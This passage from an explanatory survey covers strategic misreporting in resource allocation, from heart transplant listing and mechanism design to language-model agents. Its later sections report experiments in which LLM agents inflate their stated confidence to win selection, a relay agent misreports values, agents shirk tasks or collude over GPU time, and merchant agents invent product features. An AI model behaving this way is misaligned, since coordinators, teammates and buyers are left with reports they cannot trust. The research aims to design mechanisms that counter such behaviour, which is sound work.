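A patient can also improve their chances by joining the waiting list at more than one hospital, which is legal. *Multiple center listing for organ transplantation in the United States* recounts that the body running the US transplant network has allowed this since 1987 and voted in 2003 not to restrict it, despite repeated complaints that it favours people who can pay for extra tests and travel. Each hospital reports a real patient, but the patient competes for hearts through more than one listing.

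*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of about 50,000 adults on the heart waiting list between 2010 and 2024. Only 2.16% were on more than one list, and 80.4% of those received a heart, compared with 73.1% of the others.

The advantage grows with the distance between the hospitals. 76.0% of patients received a heart when the hospitals were within 20 nautical miles of each other, compared with 86.5% when they were more than 1,000 apart. This fits the explanation that a distant hospital gives access to a different set of donors.

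These differences partly reflect who joins a second list. A patient must be well enough to travel, and patients who died or received a heart quickly never had the chance to register again. Multi-listed patients who received a heart had waited a median of 504 days, only 86 of them after the second registration. We therefore cannot tell from these records how much a second listing would help an average patient.

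### What a policy trained on past records gets wrong

Medical committees wrote the older allocation rules by hand, but organ networks increasingly use statistical models and optimisation to rank patients. The US lung system already scores each patient on a continuous scale. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that such methods will disappoint if they treat past records as fixed facts about patients, because the records also reflect how hospitals responded to the rules of the time.

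A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose 7 of every 100 waiting patients have a balloon pump, and 20% of them would die within a month without a new heart, compared with 5% of the rest. A model trained on these records learns that a pump signals high risk, and the allocator moves pump patients up the queue. Hospitals then fit pumps to 18 more patients whose real risk is 5%. The average risk in the pump group is now

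(7 × 20% + 18 × 5%) / 25 = 9.2%.

The model still gives all 25 people a risk score of 20%. A patient who has no pump and a real risk of 10% now waits behind 18 people who are in less danger. The model predicted well on the old records and fails only because somebody acted on its predictions. Anagnostides and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

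An earlier study had the same limit. According to UChicago Medicine, Parker re-coded past patients into the six statuses before the effects of the reform were known. The new system looked better balanced across hospitals, but the study could not account for hospitals changing their treatments in response.

Retraining the model on newer records is a common remedy. The model then gives the pump less weight, hospitals respond again, and the model is retrained again. Under certain conditions the model and the hospitals eventually stop reacting to each other, but some patients may still have a pump they don't need.

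Waiting time has a similar weakness. The current rules favour patients who have waited longer at the same status, so hospitals have a reason to list stable patients early. Among the most urgent patients, the median time to a transplant was 26 days and the median time to death was 36 days. Nearly 14% of the deaths happened within a week of listing, before those patients could build up much waiting time.

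Hospitals can also affect the outcomes a model learns from. A federal contractor publishes ratings of transplant hospitals, based partly on how many patients die while waiting. About 20% of heart candidates leave the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals record more than a third of these removals as too sick for a transplant and nearly a third as "Other". If some of those patients die soon afterwards, a model that counts only deaths on the list will underestimate the danger similar patients face.

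### Proposals for a learned heart policy

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend that models rely less on device use and waiting time and more on measurements that hospitals can't easily change. They suggest using causal inference to separate factors that make a patient more urgent from factors that only accompany urgency. They also favour a continuous score over six statuses, so that a small change in treatment would no longer move a patient to a different status. But a continuous score still rewards a hospital for changing any treatment used to calculate it.

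Their other main proposal is random audits, with a penalty if a board finds that the patient's condition did not justify the device. Suppose the higher status is worth g to the hospital and the board audits one case in 20. Even if audits always recognise unjustified use, the penalty must exceed 20g to deter it. Hospitals already have to justify devices with physiological measurements, but Anagnostides and colleagues think those requirements leave too much room for unjustified use.

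Some evidence suggests that closer scrutiny can work. The regional organisations that collect organs are allowed to skip the priority list when an organ is at risk of going to waste, and by 2024 they did so for about 20% of organs. Federal officials began to scrutinise this in 2025, and the share fell to 9% by early 2026. However, it is much easier to detect that an organisation skipped the list than that a hospital used a pump unnecessarily.

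Participants can also influence what a policy aims for. The lung score weighs several factors, and the network set the weights partly by having surgeons, patients and others compare the factors two at a time. People from small rural hospitals may argue for sharing organs over longer distances because their hospitals would get more of them, while people from large urban hospitals may argue against it. Anagnostides and colleagues propose asking the public which outcomes matter and having an optimiser set the weights, but people could still overstate how much they care about an outcome that favours their own hospital.

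These are research directions, and the paper does not test a new policy. Its data show why the problem matters, but some of the patterns have innocent explanations. For example, hospitals perform more transplants in May, just after an April deadline for performance data. This is consistent with hospitals saving risky operations for the new rating period, but the effect is small, and Anagnostides and colleagues say that proving this explanation would need a more rigorous analysis.

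### Gaming or good medicine

A heart specialist could reply that much of this is medicine rather than manipulation. Six statuses can't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside, so a doctor who fits a pump to raise a patient's priority may be correcting a mistake in the rules. Parker and colleagues, whose work documents the shift, also wrote in a study of how aggressively hospitals treat waiting patients that "potential overtreatment can be understood" from the viewpoint of a physician responsible for one person.

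Individual patients often do benefit. According to a *JACC* study reported by Cardiovascular Business, patients at the hospitals that treated most aggressively waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 days at the least aggressive hospitals, and were more likely to survive.

Patients with restrictive or hypertrophic heart disease are the best example. The new rules rank people largely by the treatments they receive, and those treatments generally do not help these patients. Applied strictly, the rules could therefore leave them at the back of the queue however ill they were. A balloon pump may then be the only way to report a real need, even if it is a poor treatment for them.

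Outcomes also give some support to critics of the "gaming" account. *Analysis of the revised heart allocation policy* found fewer deaths on the waiting list after 2018. Deaths within 180 days of a transplant rose from 5.8% to 8.0%, but after adjustment for how sick the patients were, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found less death and deterioration among high-urgency patients waiting without ECMO, and similar survival three years after transplant. Survival at 90 days was about 95% in both 2019 and 2024, despite much greater use of the Impella pump (*The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026)).

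*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* examined exceptions between late 2018 and 2022. Patients with exceptions in statuses 1 and 2 were less likely to die while waiting than others in the same status, which suggests some inflation. But their risk was still much higher than that of patients in lower statuses, so no other status would have suited them better. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at greater risk than those without.

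This evidence makes it unlikely that the reform did broad harm and shows that many upgraded patients were seriously ill, but it does not show that the hearts went to the patients who needed them most. The reform also coincided with hearts travelling further, which could have reduced deaths on the waiting list regardless of how hospitals used pumps. If every hospital upgrades its patients, their order in the queue stays roughly the same, but many of them take on the risks of a pump. As with withheld kidney pairs, doctors can each make the right choice for their own patient and together leave patients worse off.

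The argument weakens the case for removing discretion altogether. An allocator that ignores balloon pumps also ignores doctors who use them to report something true that the rules left out. Audits have the same difficulty, since the board has to tell whether a doctor used a pump to correct for a gap in the rules or to game them.

### When inflating a claim has a cost

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study how a planner should share out items when participants can fake their merit at a cost. Each participant has a true merit, θ, which the planner can't see, and sends a signal, s. Sending a signal at or below θ is free, and inflating it costs η for each unit above θ. Receiving an item is worth 1. A participant's payoff is therefore

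(chance of an item) − η × (s − θ),

where the second term is zero if the participant does not inflate. The planner cares both about giving items to those with the most merit and about how well off participants are, so it counts spending on inflation as waste.

Let Q(θ) be the chance that a participant with merit θ gets an item, and U(θ) the participant's expected payoff. Any rule that participants will follow must satisfy a few constraints.

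- *Level:* U(θ) can't be more than Q(θ), because inflating never has a negative cost.
- *Slope:* U(θ) can't rise faster than η as merit increases. A participant with slightly less merit, by an amount δ, can always copy its neighbour's signal for at most ηδ more than the neighbour paid. If the neighbour's payoff were higher by more than that, copying would pay.
- *Where participants inflate:* U(θ) must rise at exactly η. A participant with δ more merit can send the same inflated signal for ηδ less, so its payoff has to be at least that much higher.

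Li and Qiu illustrate this with two participants and one item. The cost η is 1, and the chance that a participant's merit is below θ is θ². If the item goes to the higher signal, a participant with merit θ wins with probability Q(θ) = θ². Up to a merit of ½, Q rises more slowly than the slope limit, so nobody inflates. Above ½, Q rises faster than the limit but payoffs cannot, so U(θ) = θ − ¼. A participant with the highest possible merit, 1, wins for certain but spends ¼ of the item's value on inflating its signal. If it inflated less, someone with less merit would gain by copying its signal.

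The planner can reduce this waste by flattening the odds. Suppose that when both participants have a merit between 0.25 and about 0.94, a lottery decides, with odds that favour the better one just enough to keep within the slope limit. In all other cases the higher signal wins. The calculation gives these results:

| | Higher signal always wins | Lottery in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average merit of the winner | 0.80 | 0.785 |
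| Total spent on inflation | 0.146 | 0.035 |
| Chance for a participant with merit 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Chance for a participant with merit 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The lottery reduces merit only slightly and removes about three quarters of the waste. Whether this range is best depends on how the planner weighs merit against waste.

Li and Qiu prove that the best rule treats every range of merit in one of three ways. Where the odds under strict ranking rise slowly enough, it ranks strictly and nobody inflates. Elsewhere it either flattens the odds until inflating is no longer worthwhile, or ranks strictly and accepts the inflation, so reducing the inflation only partly is never best.

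In a large programme with enough items for a sizeable share of applicants, such as public housing, strict ranking produces a cutoff, and applicants close to it have the strongest reason to overstate their need. The best rule is then a lottery around the cutoff. When there is a single item and very many applicants, the best rule approaches a pure contest, but a pure contest never does as well, because a lottery among the few strongest applicants, who are nearly equal in merit, saves much of the effort they would spend competing.

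The boundaries between heart statuses are cutoffs of this kind, which is a reason to expect manipulation around them. But the model fits heart allocation only loosely. In the model, participants who inflate their need bear the burden of doing so, while in heart allocation the doctor chooses the pump and the patient bears the risk. A lottery also does more harm when the people who lose it may die.

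### Asking for more than is needed

Participants may also overstate how much they need. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and relied on what health facilities said they needed. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states might have requested more supplies than they needed.

*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) models a planner with a limited stock who visits participants one at a time. Each participant knows its own need, and the planner knows only the distribution of needs. Each unit up to the need adds 1 to the participant's payoff, and each surplus unit reduces that payoff by α, for example because of storage or waste. The planner tries to meet a fair share of everyone's need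 without running out before the later visits.

If the planner gives everyone half of what they ask for, a participant that needs four boxes will ask for eight. The planner can remove this incentive by filling each request in full up to a cap. With a cap of four boxes, a participant that needs three gets nothing useful by asking for more, and one that needs six can't get more than four.

Salamat and colleagues prove that every truthful rule that doesn't use chance works like a menu. The planner fixes a set of possible amounts, and each participant receives the one it would choose given its stated need. Lying cannot get a participant an amount it likes better.

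A cap is a menu of every amount up to a limit. A menu can also have gaps. Suppose it offers only two boxes or six, and α is 1. A participant that needs three is better off with two boxes than with six, which would leave it with three surplus ones. One that needs five prefers six boxes. The switch comes at a need of

(2 + α × 6) / (1 + α) = 4.

If α is 5, the switch comes at about 5.3, and fewer participants receive a surplus. With two visits, a cap is the best truthful rule as long as the penalty for surplus is low enough. When the penalty is high, a menu with a gap can do better. In one example, the best cap scores 0.35 on the planner's measure of fairness and a menu with a gap scores 0.37.

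Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 scenarios with three participants each to measure how much a planner loses by wrongly assuming honesty. They calculated the best rule for honest participants, then let the participants report whatever served them best. The planner's loss was largest when the stock was moderately short, averaging 36.4% when the stock covered 40% of expected need and 34.0% when it covered 60%.

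The loss is smaller when stock is very scarce, because the rule limits what anyone can get and a large request brings little extra. It is also smaller when stock is plentiful, because participants get everything they need and have no reason to exaggerate. In between, the rule responds strongly to reported need, which makes it useful when participants are honest but also easy to exploit.

The best truthful rule recovered only part of the loss. When surplus was cheap, it improved on the naive rule by an average of 12.0% if needs varied little and 7.9% if they varied a lot. It did slightly better when surplus was expensive, because participants were less tempted by extra boxes and the planner had to give away fewer to get honest reports.

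These results depend on participants not wanting more than they need. If a hospital can store or resell surplus masks and values every extra box, it will always submit whatever request gets it the most. The planner then learns nothing from the request, and the only truthful rule that doesn't use randomness gives the hospital the same amount whatever it requests.

### Lying now to change later prices

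Salamat and colleagues' planner knows in advance how needs are distributed. Many allocators have to learn this from past reports, so participants can influence what the allocator learns. The credit mechanism for kidney exchange would have this problem if the platform estimated each hospital's size from its past reports.

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies overstated need in a repeated setting. In each round, a planner can give one item, such as time on a computer, to one of several participants. Each participant's use of the item consumes a resource, such as energy, for which the planner has a fixed budget across all rounds.

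A standard method manages the budget with a shadow price, an internal price for the scarce supply. The planner subtracts the price of the energy each participant would use from that participant's value, then gives the item to the participant with the highest result. The planner raises the price after heavy use and lowers it after light use. This works well when participants report their values truthfully.

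A false report can directly change who gets the item in the current round. It can also indirectly change the price in later rounds, because that price depends on the winner's energy use. For example, a participant might hold back now to lower the price it pays later. In simulations of 1,000-round games, participants that learned by trial and error came to misreport their values under the standard method, and the items went to the wrong participants more often.

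Dai and colleagues combine three devices against this.

*Payments* deal with the direct effect. The winner pays for its own energy use at the shadow price, plus the highest net value among the other participants. Suppose the price is 0.5 per unit of energy. Participant A values the item at 0.8 and would use 0.6 units, for a net value of 0.5. Participant B values it at 0.7 and would use 0.2 units, for a net value of 0.6. B wins and pays 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so it gains 0.1. If A claims a value of 1, its reported net value rises to 0.7 and it wins, but it pays 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for an item it values at 0.8.

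*Rare updates* weaken the indirect effect. The planner divides the rounds into blocks, which Dai and colleagues call epochs, and keeps the price fixed within each one, so a lie can affect prices only from the next block. Participants in the model are impatient and value a gain one round later at only a fraction γ of the same gain now. A lie told with r rounds left in the block can therefore gain them at most about γ^r / (1 − γ) through later prices.

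*Random price checks* make lying costly straight away. About once per block, the planner picks one of the K participants at random and offers it the item at a random price between 0 and 1. The offer goes through if the participant's reported value is at least the price. If a participant exaggerates by δ, there is a chance δ that the price falls between its true value and its report. It then overpays by δ/2 on average. A participant that understates its value loses a good offer in the same way. In a block of E rounds, a lie of size δ therefore costs at least

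δ² / (2KE)

in each round, on average.

A lie can benefit a participant only if the possible gain is larger than this penalty, so participants can have a reason to lie only in the last rounds of a block. With five participants, blocks of 100 rounds and a lie of 0.1, the penalty is 0.00001. If participants value the next round half as much as this one (γ = 0.5), the possible gain is smaller than the penalty when 18 or more rounds remain, so a lie of this size can help only in about the last 17 rounds.

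The limit is much weaker for patient participants. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives 132 rounds, which is longer than the whole block, so it doesn't rule out a beneficial lie in any round. Blocks of 1,000 rounds would restore the protection, since a lie could then benefit a participant only in about the last 150. The guarantee therefore depends on blocks that are long compared with how far ahead participants look, and Dai and colleagues' results hold when the number of rounds is very large.

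The theorem shows that a nearly truthful equilibrium exists, but not that participants will find it. In the simulations, participants that learned by trial and error did end up reporting almost truthfully. The theorem doesn't cover groups that agree to lie together. It also requires payments, which a kidney platform could not charge for an organ.

Rare updates also make the planner slower to learn the right price. With T rounds and L blocks, slow learning reduces total value by about T/√L, while the price checks and the lies near the end of each block reduce it by about L. These losses are roughly equal when L is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds and a loss of around 10,000 units of value, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. With honest participants, the loss could be as low as about 1,000. Dai and colleagues call the difference the "price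 of incentives".

They then remove almost all of this extra loss by having the planner predict energy use. Participants who report almost truthfully behave predictably, so the planner can use earlier reports to estimate how much energy they would use in the next block at any given price, and set the price in advance instead of reacting afterwards. The best price and the predicted use depend on each other, so the planner solves for a price that is consistent with its own prediction. This brings the loss back to roughly the level for honest participants, about √T, but only because the payments, fixed blocks and price checks keep the reports behind the prediction close to the truth.

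## Language-model agents reporting to a coordinator

Some AI systems give the same question to several language-model agents, and a coordinator decides whose work to use. If the coordinator chooses by the agents' stated confidence, it is an allocator, and the agents can overstate their chance of success just as a hospital can overstate a patient's urgency. The simulated participants in Dai and colleagues' study learned to misreport by trial and error. A language model might misreport from the start, because a prompt can tell it how it would benefit from reporting higher confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this.

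### Six agents and two places

The test used 200 web-search queries. For each query, six agents looked for relevant documents, and the coordinator had room for contributions from two of them. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first stated the probability that its contribution was relevant, which Zhou and colleagues treat as the agent's belief.

They then held the documents, the evidence and the belief fixed, and asked the same model for a final confidence under three descriptions of the payoff. The first mentioned no reward, to measure how much a model's answer varies when asked the same question twice. The second rewarded the agent if the coordinator selected it. The third added a proper scoring rule, which rewards a stated probability most, on average, when it matches the agent's real belief.

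| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in confidence | Average distance from the belief | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection, plus a scoring rule | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The change is measured against the version without a reward. A rise of 0.218 would take a confidence of 0.50 to about 0.72. The last column covers agents whose belief would have left them outside the top two. Almost all of them claimed enough confidence to get in. The scoring rule removed about two thirds of the inflation, but half of these agents still got in.

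### Why a small lie is cheap

The scoring rule in the experiment is the Brier score. If an agent states the probability r, and y is 1 for a relevant contribution and 0 for an irrelevant one, the agent receives

1 − (r − y)².

An agent with belief q that reports r receives an average payment of 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the agent maximizes its average payment by reporting q, and misreporting by d lowers that payment by d².

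The benefit of selection does not shrink in the same way. An agent just below the cutoff gets nothing from it, and an agent just above gets all of it. If selection is worth b and the platform gives the score a weight of η, a lie of size d that wins a place is profitable whenever

b > ηd².

In the experiment, b and η were both 1. An agent with a belief of 0.60 could beat a second-place report of 0.64 by reporting 0.65. It would lose 0.05² = 0.0025 from its score and gain 1. Even an agent that reported 0.90 with a belief of 0.10 would lose only 0.64. Every lie that won a place therefore raised the agent's payoff, and the agents that stayed below the cutoff gave up a gain.

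Weighting the score more heavily would deter large lies but not small ones. To stop the lie of 0.05, η would have to be at least 400, and against a rival at 0.61, an even smaller lie would be enough. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight, there are cases close enough to the cutoff that an agent gains by lying. Li and Qiu's lottery softens the cutoff, whereas Zhou and colleagues keep it and change the payment.

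### A payment that cancels the advantage

Their proposal, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, has four parts.

1. *Cancel the benefit of selection.* The platform deducts whatever selection is worth to the agent, so winning a place brings nothing by itself.
2. *Charge for the harm to others.* A selected agent pays the value that its presence takes from the other agents. First place counts as 1 and second place as 0.63. An agent in second place keeps the third-ranked agent out, so it pays 0.63 times that agent's stated confidence.
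3. *Audit at random.* Once the reports are in, the platform checks a random selection of contributions, including some that the coordinator did not choose. If an audited contribution is relevant, its agent receives the value of its place. The platform divides this reward by the probability of an audit, so the average reward is the same as if it had checked everything.
4. *Score the stated probability.* For the audited contributions, the platform also pays the Brier score, divided by the same probability.

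An agent has a belief of 0.45, and the two highest rival reports are 0.80 and 0.50. If it reports truthfully, it wins no place. If it reports 0.55, it wins second place. It can then expect 0.63 × 0.45 = 0.28 for a relevant contribution, but it loses 0.63 × 0.50 = 0.32 for displacing its rival. The false report also lowers its score by 0.10² = 0.01.

| Payment rule | Selection benefit | Expected reward minus charge | Score | Gain from the lie |
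|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit plus score | +1 | none | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| Compensated score | 0 | none | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

An agent with a belief of 0.60 that reports honestly would win second place, expect a reward of 0.38, and be charged 0.32. The difference of 0.06 is its marginal product, which is also the reward that Agarwal and colleagues recommended for hospitals that submit pairs.

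The charge and the audited reward make an honest report a best choice, but other reports that don't change the selection can do equally well. In one controlled case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without losing money. The score breaks these ties. With all four parts, the honest report is the agent's only best choice on average, whatever the others report, so the payment is strategyproof for agents that care only about their average payoff in the current round.

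The compensated score in the table is the simpler alternative. It cancels the benefit of selection and pays the score, with no charge and no reward for relevance. Zhou and colleagues take it from earlier work by Craig Boutilier. Like the fuller payment, it makes honesty the only best choice, but under the fuller payment an agent loses more if its lie changes the selection. That matters if agents make mistakes when they work out which report pays best.

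### Agents with a calculator

Zhou and colleagues tested both payments on the same 200 queries and gave the models access to a calculator that showed the expected payoff of each number an agent could report. The calculator did not mark the best number, and the model still chose what to submit.

| | Selection benefit plus score | Compensated score | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
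| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with exactly the truthful allocation | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports with the highest expected payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Under the rule that rewards lying, agents with the calculator crossed the cutoff more often than agents without it (75.3% against 51.6%). This suggests that some of the earlier restraint came from poor arithmetic. Under the two compensated rules, the same tool led the agents to report almost exactly what they believed.

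Audited pivot scoring let fewer agents cross the cutoff, but the compensated score reproduced the truthful allocation more often. An exact match requires the right two agents in the right order, so a small error that swaps first and second place prevents a match without any agent crossing the cutoff. The compensated score's lead of seven percentage points in exact matches is probably real (confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5 points). The difference in crossings is small enough that Zhou and colleagues call it only numerical.

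To study mistakes directly, one experiment replaced the model's choice with a program that picks the highest-paying report, then added random errors to the program's calculations. With errors of about 0.05 in each estimated payoff, the selection was wrong in 18.6% of cases under the compensated score and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. If the platform misjudges the value of selection by 5%, agents still have a small incentive to lie, and the share of exact matches falls from 100% to about 15% under the compensated score and 46.5% under the fuller payment. Giving the compensated score eight times the weight brings its results close to those of the fuller payment, but multiplies the variance of that part of the payments by 64.

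The same program shows how much perfectly calculated gaming would harm the coordinator's results. Zhou and colleagues rated the final list of documents from 0 to 1 by how well it ranked the relevant ones. The list scored 0.453 with honest reports, 0.274 when only selection was rewarded, 0.328 when the score was added to the reward, and 0.452 with audited pivot scoring. In a second test, six specialist agents diagnosed faults in 50 databases, and the coordinator passed on two diagnoses. By the benchmark's measure, the two diagnoses succeeded 50% of the time when only selection was rewarded, 63% with the score added, and 91% with audited pivot scoring.

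Making agents better at judging their own work does not solve this problem. When Zhou and colleagues let the agents revise their beliefs together first, the average error of those beliefs fell by half. Under the selection benefit plus score, the reports that maximized an agent's reward still differed from the improved beliefs by 0.221, and the coordinator made the truthful selection on only 2.5% of queries. The same problem could also affect systems such as *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), which auctions reasoning steps among models and tools. *Agora* uses calibrated rather than raw confidence, which helps with an agent that is honestly overconfident, but an agent that knew about the correction could inflate its number further.

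### How far the confidence experiment goes

The experiment is good evidence that language models respond to a payoff stated in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use, because most coordinators do not spell out the reward for selection, and four of the six agents ran on small models. The belief is an earlier answer from the same model, and a second answer without any reward differed from it by 0.185 on average, so the comparison with the neutral version matters more than the raw distance from the belief.

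The evidence for the remedy is even narrower. Zhou and colleagues tested the two compensated payments on language models only with the calculator, so it is unknown whether models would report honestly without it. The calculator also requires each agent's belief and the other agents' reports, which an agent in a real system may not have.

Auditing is also difficult in practice, because the audits must cover contributions that the coordinator never used, and somebody must be able to tell whether each one was right. If the platform checks only one contribution in ten, it makes rare, large payments. In the web-search test, this made payments 15 times as variable as they were under full auditing, and the platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

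The proof assumes that the platform controls and correctly values everything an agent gains from selection. If a company gains customers whenever a coordinator selects its agent, the platform cannot easily deduct that benefit. The proof also doesn't cover agents that collude, agents that change their answers to look better, or who funds the payments.

### Altered reports and unpopular work

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agents an incentive without attaching a specific reward or penalty to each report. In one experiment, a coordinator sends two simulated drones to explore cells on a map, each worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first drone knows the values. It relays them to the second drone, which chooses before the first does. The first drone is instructed to put the team's total ahead of its own score.

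The relay gave false values in 72 of 128 reports (56%), with some in each of the eight runs. Most often it described a cell worth 2 points as worth 1, or the reverse. In one round it reported a 1-point cell as worth 2 and a 2-point cell as worth 0. The second drone took the 1-point cell, which left the 2-point cell for the relay. Honest reports would have given the team the same total, so the lie only changed who got the points. Similarly, a hospital that trades an A–O pair with its own O–A pair moves its patient ahead of someone else's.

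Some of the false reports do not fit Huang and colleagues' interpretation of this pattern as a calculated strategy. In a later round of the same run, the relay described a hazard worth −1 as a cell worth 1, and the team would have lost points if the other drone had chosen it. All eight runs gave the relay the same two goals, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 72 errors it would have made with nothing to gain.

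Another experiment in the same study is closer to hospitals that leave hard cases to others. Three agents had five rounds to divide up three steps of a project, and the prompt included a warning that the project would fail unless they covered every step. Each step took four units of time, but one was worth 5 points and the other two 1 point each. The agents put off the low-scoring steps, hoping another agent would take them, and the project failed in all three runs. This shows that such failures can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often, because the prompt described the agents as reward-seeking and there were only three runs.

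A third experiment put three agents, A, B and C, in a queue for a graphics processor. Each needed ten hours, and only 20 hours were cheap. After finishing a stage of its job, an agent could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A used this power after its first stage, and it promoted C every time. When the move was free, A and C tended to share the cheap hours, and B could not finish its job. An $80 fee shortened the alliance. These agents used a permitted move as a group, without saying anything false. Neither Zhou and colleagues' proof nor Dai and colleagues' theorem covers this possibility.

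Real computing clusters may face false reports from AI agents. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) considers giving priority to short trial jobs, so that agents get quick feedback on their experiments. The paper notes that an agent could label a production job as a trial. It presents this as a risk for designers to plan for and reports no cases.

### Claims that nobody can check

Audits require a way to find out the truth, which platforms often lack. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model merchants that write product listings and compete for buyers, who prefer products with more attractive features. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model, despite being prompted to be honest.

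The platform in this simulation sees only complaints, and some complaints are mistaken. Its penalty lowers a merchant's reputation, and with it future sales, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the merchant's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075 in the simulation, forgives the complaints that an honest merchant would attract by mistake. The factor with λ, about 3.6, corrects for the fact that buyers are slower to question a trusted merchant. If 17.5% of buyers complain, a merchant with no reputation loses 0.10c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c.

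The penalty protected buyers even when the merchants kept lying, because merchants with low ratings sold less. To change what the merchants wrote, Yang and colleagues had to add a short note to the prompt whenever a merchant's score fell, asking it to reconsider what might have reduced its sales. Merchants that received the note invented far fewer features, while merchants whose reputation could not fall continued as before. Describing the reputation rule in the prompt did not have the same effect. Like Zhou and colleagues' calculator, the note helped the model connect its report with its payoff, a step assumed in the economic theory.

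### Rules that already reward the truth

In most experiments so far, an agent could benefit from a false report. Researchers have also tested language models under rules that remove this incentive, and the models were often honest.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit ranked lists to a program that matched, for example, five students with five schools. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. Under deferred acceptance, a strategyproof rule in which schools accept applicants provisionally and can replace them with ones they prefer, the agents gave their true rankings about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under random serial dictatorship, where students take turns choosing in a random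 order, 99% to 100% of the agents' reports were truthful.

The Boston rule makes each acceptance final, so a student rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already full. Listing a safer school first can therefore get the student a better place. Agents often misreported under this rule, and those that did usually got a better place than they would have by reporting honestly. An adjusted form of deferred acceptance, which produces better matches for students but sometimes lets them gain by misreporting, fell in between at 87%, and misreporting under it often backfired.

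These results suggest that a strategyproof rule is more useful with language models than with people, since the models mostly follow the incentive. But the near-perfect scores may also come partly from recalling textbooks, because some agents named the matching rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. Agents could not recall the best strategy for a newly designed allocator in this way. Strategyproofness also did not always ensure truthful reports. Under top trading cycles, the housing-market procedure that Roth and colleagues adapted for kidney exchange in 2004, Gemini's agents were truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time.

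Older and smaller models fail to bid their true values even in simple auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always a best choice there, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Values ran from 0 to 49. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, first with sealed bids and then with a price that rises until only one bidder is left.

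| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

A bidder that underbids in this auction gains nothing and sometimes loses an item it would have bought at a profit, so these misreports are mistakes. Both formats give the same incentives, but the rising price breaks the decision into simple choices to stay or leave. Explanations also helped in a school-matching test, where telling the models why honest rankings are safe cut the average error in their rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that told them to plan ahead or think about their opponents made their choices worse overall. More capable models were already close to truthful and had little to gain from either kind of help.

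Whether agents report truthfully can depend more on the model than on the rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran a strategyproof auction 30 times with each of two models. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout but in only one run with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's bids were on average within about 1 of the true value of 90, and the item went to the right bidder every time with both models. A false report is therefore not proof of gaming. The confidence experiment is stronger evidence of gaming because the inflation appeared when the payoff rewarded it and shrank when the payoff penalized it.

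### Bidding for a share

Some allocators divide a resource in proportion to what participants bid, a method that Frank Kelly proposed for network capacity. Each participant pays its own bid. The division maximizes total value if participants ignore their own effect on the price, but it can lose up to a quarter of that value if they take the effect into account.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, put agents based on Google's Gemini Pro into this game. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. An agent that bids x against a rival's bid y earns

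2x/(x + y) − x.

The Nash equilibrium is for each agent to bid 0.5. When the prompt asked the agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, their bids settled there over repeated play.

The result changed with a different prompt, which told the agents that they would play ten rounds. It also gave them a "key insight": if they all lower their bids by the same factor, each keeps the same share and pays less. It advised them to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish a rival that took advantage. The table shows the payoffs as the bids fall, and its last row covers an agent that breaks the arrangement.

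| Agent 1 bids | Agent 2 bids | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
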